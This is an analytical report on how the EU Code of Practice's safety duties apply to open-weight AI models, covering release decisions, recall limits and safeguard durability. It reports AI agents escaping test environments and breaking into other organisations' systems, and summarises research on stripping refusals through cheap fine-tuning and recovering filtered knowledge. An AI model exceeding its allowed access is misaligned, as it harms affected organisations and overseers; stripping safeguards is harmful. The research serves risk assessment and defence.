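# Open-weight models and the safety duties of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

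## The Code's safety chapter and the developers who publish weights

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to nearly every developer of such models. The third, on safety and security (the safety chapter), applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They commit to assessing a model's large-scale risks before release, reducing those risks, monitoring the model afterwards and reporting serious incidents.

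Many advanced models are hosted, meaning users can reach them only through servers run by the developer or a contracted host. Other developers publish their model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, even if the developer doesn't release the training data and code. A user with suitable hardware can then run it offline, fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose), and share original or altered copies.

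A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up several controls. The operator of a hosted model can log what users ask and what the model answers, close the account of a user who seeks help with a weapon, and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. When people run a downloaded copy, the developer doesn't receive their prompts and has no account to close. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it, and deleting the original files from a website doesn't remove existing copies. Some publishers of weights also run a hosted version of the same model, and they keep these controls over that version only.

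### Article 55 and the limit of the open-source exemption

The binding rules stand in the AI Act itself, in force since August 2024. The Act's most demanding class of general-purpose models consists of those with "systemic risk", and Article 55 lays four duties on their providers (a provider is the party that the Act holds responsible for a model on the EU market). Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, sets them out. The provider must:

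- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means organised attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, and take possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

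The Act applies to providers anywhere if their models reach the EU market, and its definition of a provider includes those who release models free of charge.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). A provider can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, and Article 52 (European Commission's online edition of the Act) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

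Open-source developers get a narrow exemption. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The licence must let users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and Osborne reads the Act's recitals as denying the exemption to developers who charge for the model. The exemption therefore does not cover all open-weight models, many of which have licences too restrictive to qualify.

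These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties whether the model is open-source or hosted. This limit is reasonable. Outsiders can inspect a published model, so publication can replace some of the paperwork, but not risk reduction, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid is no less able to do so when its weights are public.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

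Article 55 gives little detail on how to "assess and mitigate" risks, so the Code provides it. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for companies that sign on whether they adhere to the Code. It is less clear how much legal protection this gives them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but the preamble of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

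A signatory to the safety chapter makes ten commitments. It will adopt a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) that sets out how it manages systemic risks, identify those risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable before it goes ahead. It will implement safety mitigations, secure the model against theft and tampering, and send the AI Office a Model Report on each model. It will also assign responsibility for risk inside the company, report serious incidents, and keep records and publish summaries where needed. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

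Mistral AI, the French developer of several open-weight models, signed the Code. So did OpenAI, which has published the open-weight gpt-oss models in addition to its hosted ones. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's list of signatories, in a copy from September 2026, does not include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Meta publicly refused to sign the Code, objecting that the rules would hold back innovation and accusing Europe of taking "the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. Meta still has the same duties under Article 55, but a provider outside the Code has to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expect such providers to face closer scrutiny, and CSET regards the Code as a signal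 of the rigour that the Commission will look for in any alternative. On that reading, the safety chapter is the practical yardstick for Meta too.

### Dates and first enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that day on. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026 that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change that deadline, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

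The AI Office used its investigatory powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is more credible because he is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has withheld the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai has had to answer questions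 about safety.

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers best known for hosted models, escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response in mid-October, and on 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which of them took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported, that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This matters for any comparison with open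 weights, because developers that control the servers evidently cannot always see everything a model does on them.

According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) still described the Commission in late November as gathering information. The Code's text appears unchanged since July 2025. The closest thing to an update is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report of 28 October on how to interpret the eighth commitment, which covers responsibility inside the company. The report offers recommendations and a checklist but does not amend the Code.

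### Which open-weight models cross the threshold

The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wrote it for "about 5-15 providers", according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces above the final text. They warn that the compute threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and they urge the Commission to raise it, add other criteria, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

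The number of models above the threshold was already rising. Osborne cites a tally of 25 in February 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, and Soder and Prović put the number at about 33 that July. These figures are for models, and one provider may have several, so they are closer to the drafters' figure than they look. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more within months. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it had not committed to a change when Bertuzzi's article appeared.

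The evidence on an open-weight model's training compute depends on how much its developer has disclosed. Meta gave a figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that Mistral Large 2 is above the threshold. For the Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek models in the table below, a rule of thumb gives a rough value: six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

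| Model | Training compute | Basis | Developer signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's own figure | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | above 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 3 to 7 × 10^24 | rough estimate from the chip-hours OpenAI reported | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | about 5 × 10^24 | rule of thumb | No |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | about 4 × 10^24 | rule of thumb | No |
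| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | about 3 × 10^24 | rule of thumb | No |

The rule of thumb leaves out some later stages of training, so the bottom three values are probably a little low. More importantly, these models date from 2024 and 2025, and a successor trained with two or three times the compute would exceed the threshold. Only the models in the first two rows are plausibly in scope on compute alone, and because both were released before August 2025, their providers have until August 2027 to comply. A higher threshold could take both models out of scope.

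The absence of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai from the list of signatories therefore shows little. A developer has no duties under Article 55 if all its models stay below 10^25 and the Commission has not singled it out. But compute figures are largely self-declared. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute claims.

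### What open-source developers asked for in the drafts

In the plan at the start of the third draft, from March 2025, the Code's drafters acknowledged that commitments "may need to be adapted" for providers that release weights freely and so have different tools for assessing and mitigating risk.

Hugging Face, whose platform hosts a large share of the world's published models, responded within days. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) welcomed several changes, including the effort to avoid repeating, for derived models, work already done on the original. Its main complaint was about the list of compulsory risks. Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable, but argued that the other three presented open developers with "an impossible challenge" because there was no settled scientific method for assessing them. A large company could produce something that looked like diligence, it said,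 but a small team that depended on shared, checkable research could not. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and asked the drafters to move all three risks at least to the optional list until the next review. It also rejected the assumption of 5 to 15 providers, arguing that small teams were already reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on open models.

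Hugging Face lost on its main point, as the final text keeps all four risks compulsory. Its dismissal of loss of control also looks less convincing since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems. Its argument about method is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether a small developer can show due diligence by any agreed standard, and an incident at a large laboratory does not provide one.

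Hugging Face objected that the third draft mostly tied proportionality to the size of the risk and seldom to the size of the developer. A recital of the final chapter says that simplified compliance should be possible for small and mid-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting, and these companies may ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. Because these allowances depend on company size, they don't apply to large developers that publish weights, such as Meta and Alibaba.

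The Code makes few allowances specifically for open weights. The final recitals do not repeat the drafters' remark about adapting commitments, and the remaining allowances are in individual measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the security controls against unauthorised access apply only until the developer publicly releases or retires the model. Ending them at public release is sensible because anyone can then download the weights. Public release also counts as one way to give independent evaluators the access that the Code requires. The duties to mitigate risk, monitor the model and report serious incidents have no exemption for providers who have published the weights.

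## Deciding to publish a model that cannot be recalled

Before a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter sets out how the signatory decides, and Measure 4.2 sets out what it does next. Neither measure has separate rules for open-weight models, although a mistaken decision about an open-weight model is much harder to correct.

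### Tiers, margin and the decision to proceed

The Code sets no acceptable level of risk. Signatories set their own for each systemic risk they identify. They must define risk tiers for the four compulsory risks, but can use other criteria for the rest where tiers are unsuitable. A tier is a level of capability at which the danger becomes more serious. For biological weapons, one might begin where a model gives a novice real help in making a known pathogen. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. Signatories explain in their Frameworks how they use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable.

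The signatory must also leave a safety margin, so a model that scores just below a tier may still fail. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that understated what the model can do, and mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no figure for it.

If the risks are acceptable with that margin, the signatory may go ahead. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add mitigations and assess the risks again. In the Model Report, the signatory must justify a decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory keeps assessing the model after release, so it may later have to reverse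 the decision.

### What withdrawal and recall can still reach

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the distinction is also useful for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to bring back, shut down or disable what the provider has already supplied.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows why a published model is hard to recall, although its training compute was probably too low for the Act's systemic-risk duties to apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month, or about 100,000 a day. That isn't a count of users, since one automated system can download the same files many times. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous capability and deleted the files the same day, new downloads from that page would stop, but anyone who already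 had a copy could upload it elsewhere. OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-120b*, also directs users to other download channels. Because the model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, many holders don't depend on a hosting company that might cooperate with a recall.

Measure 4.2 gives "adjusting licenses" as one way to restrict a model, but licences do little against people who are willing to break them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Adjusting the licence would achieve even less for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. Stricter terms could cover only a later version.

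A recall would amount to asking people to delete their copies. Companies that run the model for customers would probably comply, which would make it harder for casual users to reach. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but they see no reliable way to stop people using or sharing existing copies. A weapons tier is meant to guard against people who want help with a weapon, and they have every reason to ignore the request.

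A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, unlike a model whose weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

The Commission's powers don't solve the problem. The Future of Life Institute includes model recalls among the enforcement actions open to the Commission since August 2026, but a developer can't recall copies it doesn't control. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before they proceed. If published weights turn out to be dangerous, none of the remedies listed in the measure can meet that requirement. Only the decision not to publish is fully effective, and that option ends once the weights are released.

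### Why the work moves before release

Several of the Code's general rules become more demanding when a model cannot be recalled, which in effect encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release. Özcan and colleagues describe the Code as encouraging this because monitoring is difficult afterwards, but the final text does not specifically instruct open-weight developers to do so.

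When setting a safety margin for a hosted model, the developer estimates how likely it is that someone will get around the safeguards. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model without its input and output filters, and people can often train away its refusals. The Code lists both the release strategy and a model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as sources of systemic risk. A developer that publishes weights should therefore start from what the model can do without its safeguards and count only the safeguards it can show will last.

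Later capability gains also matter more for open-weight models. A model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools, more computing time per answer or further training. A developer that hosts its model can reassess and restrict it when that happens. Published weights stay in circulation, so their developer has to judge before release how much more dangerous such improvements could make the model.

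Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter requires evaluators to match the relevant misuse actors' skill at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Misusers of a hosted model must use an interface the developer controls, but misusers of an open-weight model can retrain it. Evaluators of an open-weight model must therefore retrain it too, with at least as much skill and money as those misusers have.

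The developer decides which adversaries to consider when it writes its risk scenarios, and assuming less capable ones makes a reassuring result more likely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers routinely leave these assumptions implicit or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that they specify the adversary's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. This would at least stop a developer from choosing the adversary after seeing the scores.

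Developers can also release a model in two stages. Measure 5.1 lists initially holding back the weights as a possible safety mitigation, and Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged releases. The developer first offers the model through its own servers, perhaps to a small group, and publishes the weights only after watching how people use it. The developer can also let users fine-tune the hosted model on unrestricted data, so that it can observe more realistic misuse. Staging does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait for the weights.

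Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also notes that Anthropic, after extensive evaluations, could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still restrict that model if the doubt proves justified. A developer with the same doubt about a model whose weights it plans to publish would need a much wider safety margin, because it could not recall them.

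### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the test. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question was whether publishing the larger model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

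In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI modified a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. They made a copy that refused almost no unsafe requests, and trained further copies to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

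They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four further biology tests.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
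|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | lower | within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | lower | significantly above all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | about equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
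| Professional-level hacking competitions | lower | not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | both 0% without hints | not tested |

Testing the model only as released isn't enough. In the written answers on biological threats, that version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it passed the expert baseline of roughly 20%. On finding errors in protocols, even the modified model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%.

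Extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional-level problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each one to solve 75% of the problems. They attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to publish.

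METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the method before release and published its assessment in October 2025. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the assessment. It removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

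METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology and chemistry in advance, but disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified model mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the thresholds. The Code would partly fix this by requiring signatories to include measurable tiers in their Frameworks and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The public might still see nothing, because signatories publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

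OpenAI's test also leaves out some adversaries. It is close to what Appendix 3.2 requires for a criminal group, since few such groups could match OpenAI's training methods. But METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced actors. The scenario would exclude a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result, which others could then misuse. Wallace and colleagues add that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model.

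The gpt-oss result dates from August 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its hosted ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds for biology, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. This is only a rough inference, but it suggests that a developer publishing now can't rely on the gpt-oss result.

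### Marginal risk and a baseline that only rises

OpenAI based its case for release partly on the comparison with other open models. Because a developer can do so little after publishing weights, Wallace and colleagues emphasized marginal risk more than earlier OpenAI releases had. Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its extra training.

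The argument is persuasive. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

However, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. If five developers in turn publish a model that scores three points above the best one available, the public baseline rises by 15 points, even if each developer regards its own three points as negligible. The baseline can't fall again, because nobody can recall the earlier models. Wallace and colleagues warn of this effect and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

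Measuring the baseline is difficult too. The OpenAI team didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer way to be wrong when deciding whether to release a model. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so part of the comparison was out of date before OpenAI published anything.

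Measure 4.1 limits how far a signatory can take the marginal-risk argument. Its tiers depend on what a model can do, so a model can reach a tier even if other models already have. The signatory may still consider rival models when it estimates the risk, and it defines in its own Framework what reaching a tier means. It could therefore include marginal risk in its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

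### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2 of the safety chapter lets a signatory treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that its provider reported to the AI Office. The signatory must also have sufficient visibility into the reference model's characteristics and no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

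The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. Its scores on general and risk-specific benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous.

A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

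- independent external evaluation of the risk before release;
- free access for outside evaluators to support monitoring after release;
- six-monthly updates of the Model Report, if the model qualifies for every identified risk;
- publication of a summary of the Model Report.

The signatory must still conduct its own assessment of the model, implement mitigations, monitor the model and report serious incidents. It must also justify the comparison in its Model Report. For a publisher of weights, the exemption from external evaluation matters most, because it removes an outside check at the last point where a warning could stop the release.

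Published weights make a model easier to use as a reference. The Code presumes that a signatory has enough visibility into a reference model if it developed the model or has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters. Companies keep the weights of their hosted models secret, so a competitor can seldom meet that standard. But any signatory can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, benchmark it and retrain it to see what it can do. The weights give the signatory a much better case that it knows enough, though they don't create the presumption on their own, because a full assessment may also need information about training that Meta hasn't released. The model also meets the date condition without any assessment under the Code, because it came out in 2024.

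The route is harder for a developer that wants to publish weights and use a hosted model as the reference, even one of its own with identical scores. People can strip the safeguards from the published model and run it unobserved, so the scenario is probably materially different from the hosted model's.

Small increases can accumulate here as well. Appendix 2 does not prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming a reference itself once its provider has completed and reported the required assessment. If a reference later loses its status, signatories that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped. An open-weight model could therefore undergo an external evaluation long after its weights have spread.

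### Where the security commitment ends

Commitment 6, the duty to secure a model, lapses once the model's weights are public. Until then it is important, because a thief who leaks the weights takes the release decision away from the developer.

Another exemption applies marginal-risk reasoning directly. A model needs no protection under Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Each stronger open-weight release can therefore free other developers from securing their weaker models. The Code does not specify whether a model must be weaker in every dangerous field or only overall, which matters for a model that is mediocre overall but good at biology.

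Publishing one version of a model shouldn't end the protection of its other versions. OpenAI did not release the copies of gpt-oss that it had trained for the worst-case test. If a signatory made such copies of a systemic-risk model, then on the most sensible reading of the Code it would have to keep securing their unpublished weights unless a stronger model was already available to download.

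## Safety mitigations that remain in published weights

The duty to limit a model's misuse continues after its weights become public, although the duty to secure the model ends. Measure 5.1 of the safety chapter, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It names two kinds of pressure, jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model until the safeguards stop working).

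### Two readings of the release clause

Signatories choose their mitigations "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A publisher of weights might read this as permission to use different measures, arguing that it shouldn't be faulted for lacking a prompt filter when it can't filter what people type into their own copies. A regulator might read it as requiring stronger safeguards in the weights, to make up for the filters and account bans the developer has given up.

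The rest of the chapter lets developers choose their mitigations, provided the result is safe enough. Measure 5.1 lists eight mitigations only as examples, and a recital welcomes "alternative means" from providers who can demonstrate equal or better safety. Commitment 5 still requires mitigations that keep the systemic risks acceptable, and another recital says signatories will interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating those risks. None of these passages allows a developer to leave more risk in place because it has fewer mitigations available.

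Z.ai, which publishes model weights, has reached a similar view. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) argues that releasing weights removes most of a developer's controls over deployment, so developers should set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively than for a hosted model. Z.ai hasn't signed the Code, so the framework isn't an interpretation of Measure 5.1, but it does show that support for the stricter standard isn't limited to regulators.

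The stricter reading still allows publication. A model with little dangerous capability needs few mitigations, which was the reasoning behind OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. The clause is harder to meet when a model is acceptable only because of its safeguards.

### The eight examples after download

The table takes the Code's examples in order.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | After download | Main limit |
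|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Survives | Retraining on the missing material restores the knowledge |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Filters survive only if users keep them; monitoring by the developer needs hosting | Users can switch the filter off |
| Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse | Survives, but weakly | Cheap retraining removes it |
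| Staging access | Needs hosting | Ends when the weights become public |
| Offering safety tools to other actors | Survives only if users keep them | Protects only those who want protection |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Survives for unaltered weights | A guarantee for one set of weights doesn't cover a retrained copy |
| Tools for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identification | Survives only if users keep them | A modified copy can drop its identification |
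| Emerging mitigations, such as making a model's reasoning transparent | Depends on the technique | Legible reasoning helps only if someone checks it |

Several of these mitigations depend on companion tools that a developer publishes alongside the weights, typically a small separate model that screens prompts and answers. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release but trivial for users to disable. A filter won't stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person will run the model without it. But a bank that builds a customer chatbot on an open-weight model has good reason to keep the filter, since it protects the bank if customers try to misuse the chatbot.

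To try to stop that second person, a publisher of weights can use two of the eight example mitigations: changing the model's behaviour and filtering its training data.

### Refusal training, unlearning and tamper resistance

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals in 21 open-weight models survive nine kinds of tampering. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each attack, the study looked for the most harmful version of the model that kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. This condition excludes models that agree to everything but have become too damaged to help.

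All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. They had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, but size alone evidently doesn't protect refusals, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 reached 0.93 after training on 64 examples in a separate, smaller trial.

In April 2026, researchers evaluating Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a more recent and more capable model, cut its refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. This took an expert about 10 hours and less than $500 of computing. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the TamperBench results.

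Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during safety training. Five of the 21 models had defences of this general kind. TAR reduced harm the most, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

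Developers' claims about such defences need outside checks. Research papers often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (individual updates of the weights). Independent testers usually defeat such defences within several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

The defences do have some use. One carefully tuned defence cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. That could protect a company from accidentally damaging its own copy, since fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, but it doesn't satisfy a measure that explicitly covers deliberate attacks.

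Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a trained model. The model then seems not to know the subject, but most of the knowledge remains. Unlearning only blocks access to it, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore that access.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model is never trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final stage. Another version used a classifier in the final training stage to restore flagged documents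 that it classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The test questions covered knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material.

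The study also found clear failures:

- **Information in the prompt.** When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. A user with a search tool could supply such passages, though someone who can find them may not need much help from the model.
- **Combined attacks.** Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no version resisted fine-tuning and supplied passages together.
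- **False information.** The team also tried training models on deliberately wrong biology. This often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.
- **Behaviour.** Filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably produce a model that resists attempts to make it toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, and not for general tendencies.

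The last failure limits how much filtering can reduce the four compulsory risks. Filtering suits biological and chemical weapons best, since they depend on specialised knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider the value of filtering there an open question. Manipulation and loss of control depend partly on a model's tendencies, where the evidence for filtering is weakest. Yet the Code's example of filtering is removing data that might produce undesirable tendencies.

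Even in biology, whether data filtering works depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, but they can't say exactly why because developers seldom disclose how much they filtered or how. Casper co-led *Deep Ignorance*, so their favourable view of filtering in general isn't independent support for that study.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

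Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that a training run of ten thousand steps against a *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50 in compute. They treat a run of that length as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted runs of up to that length.

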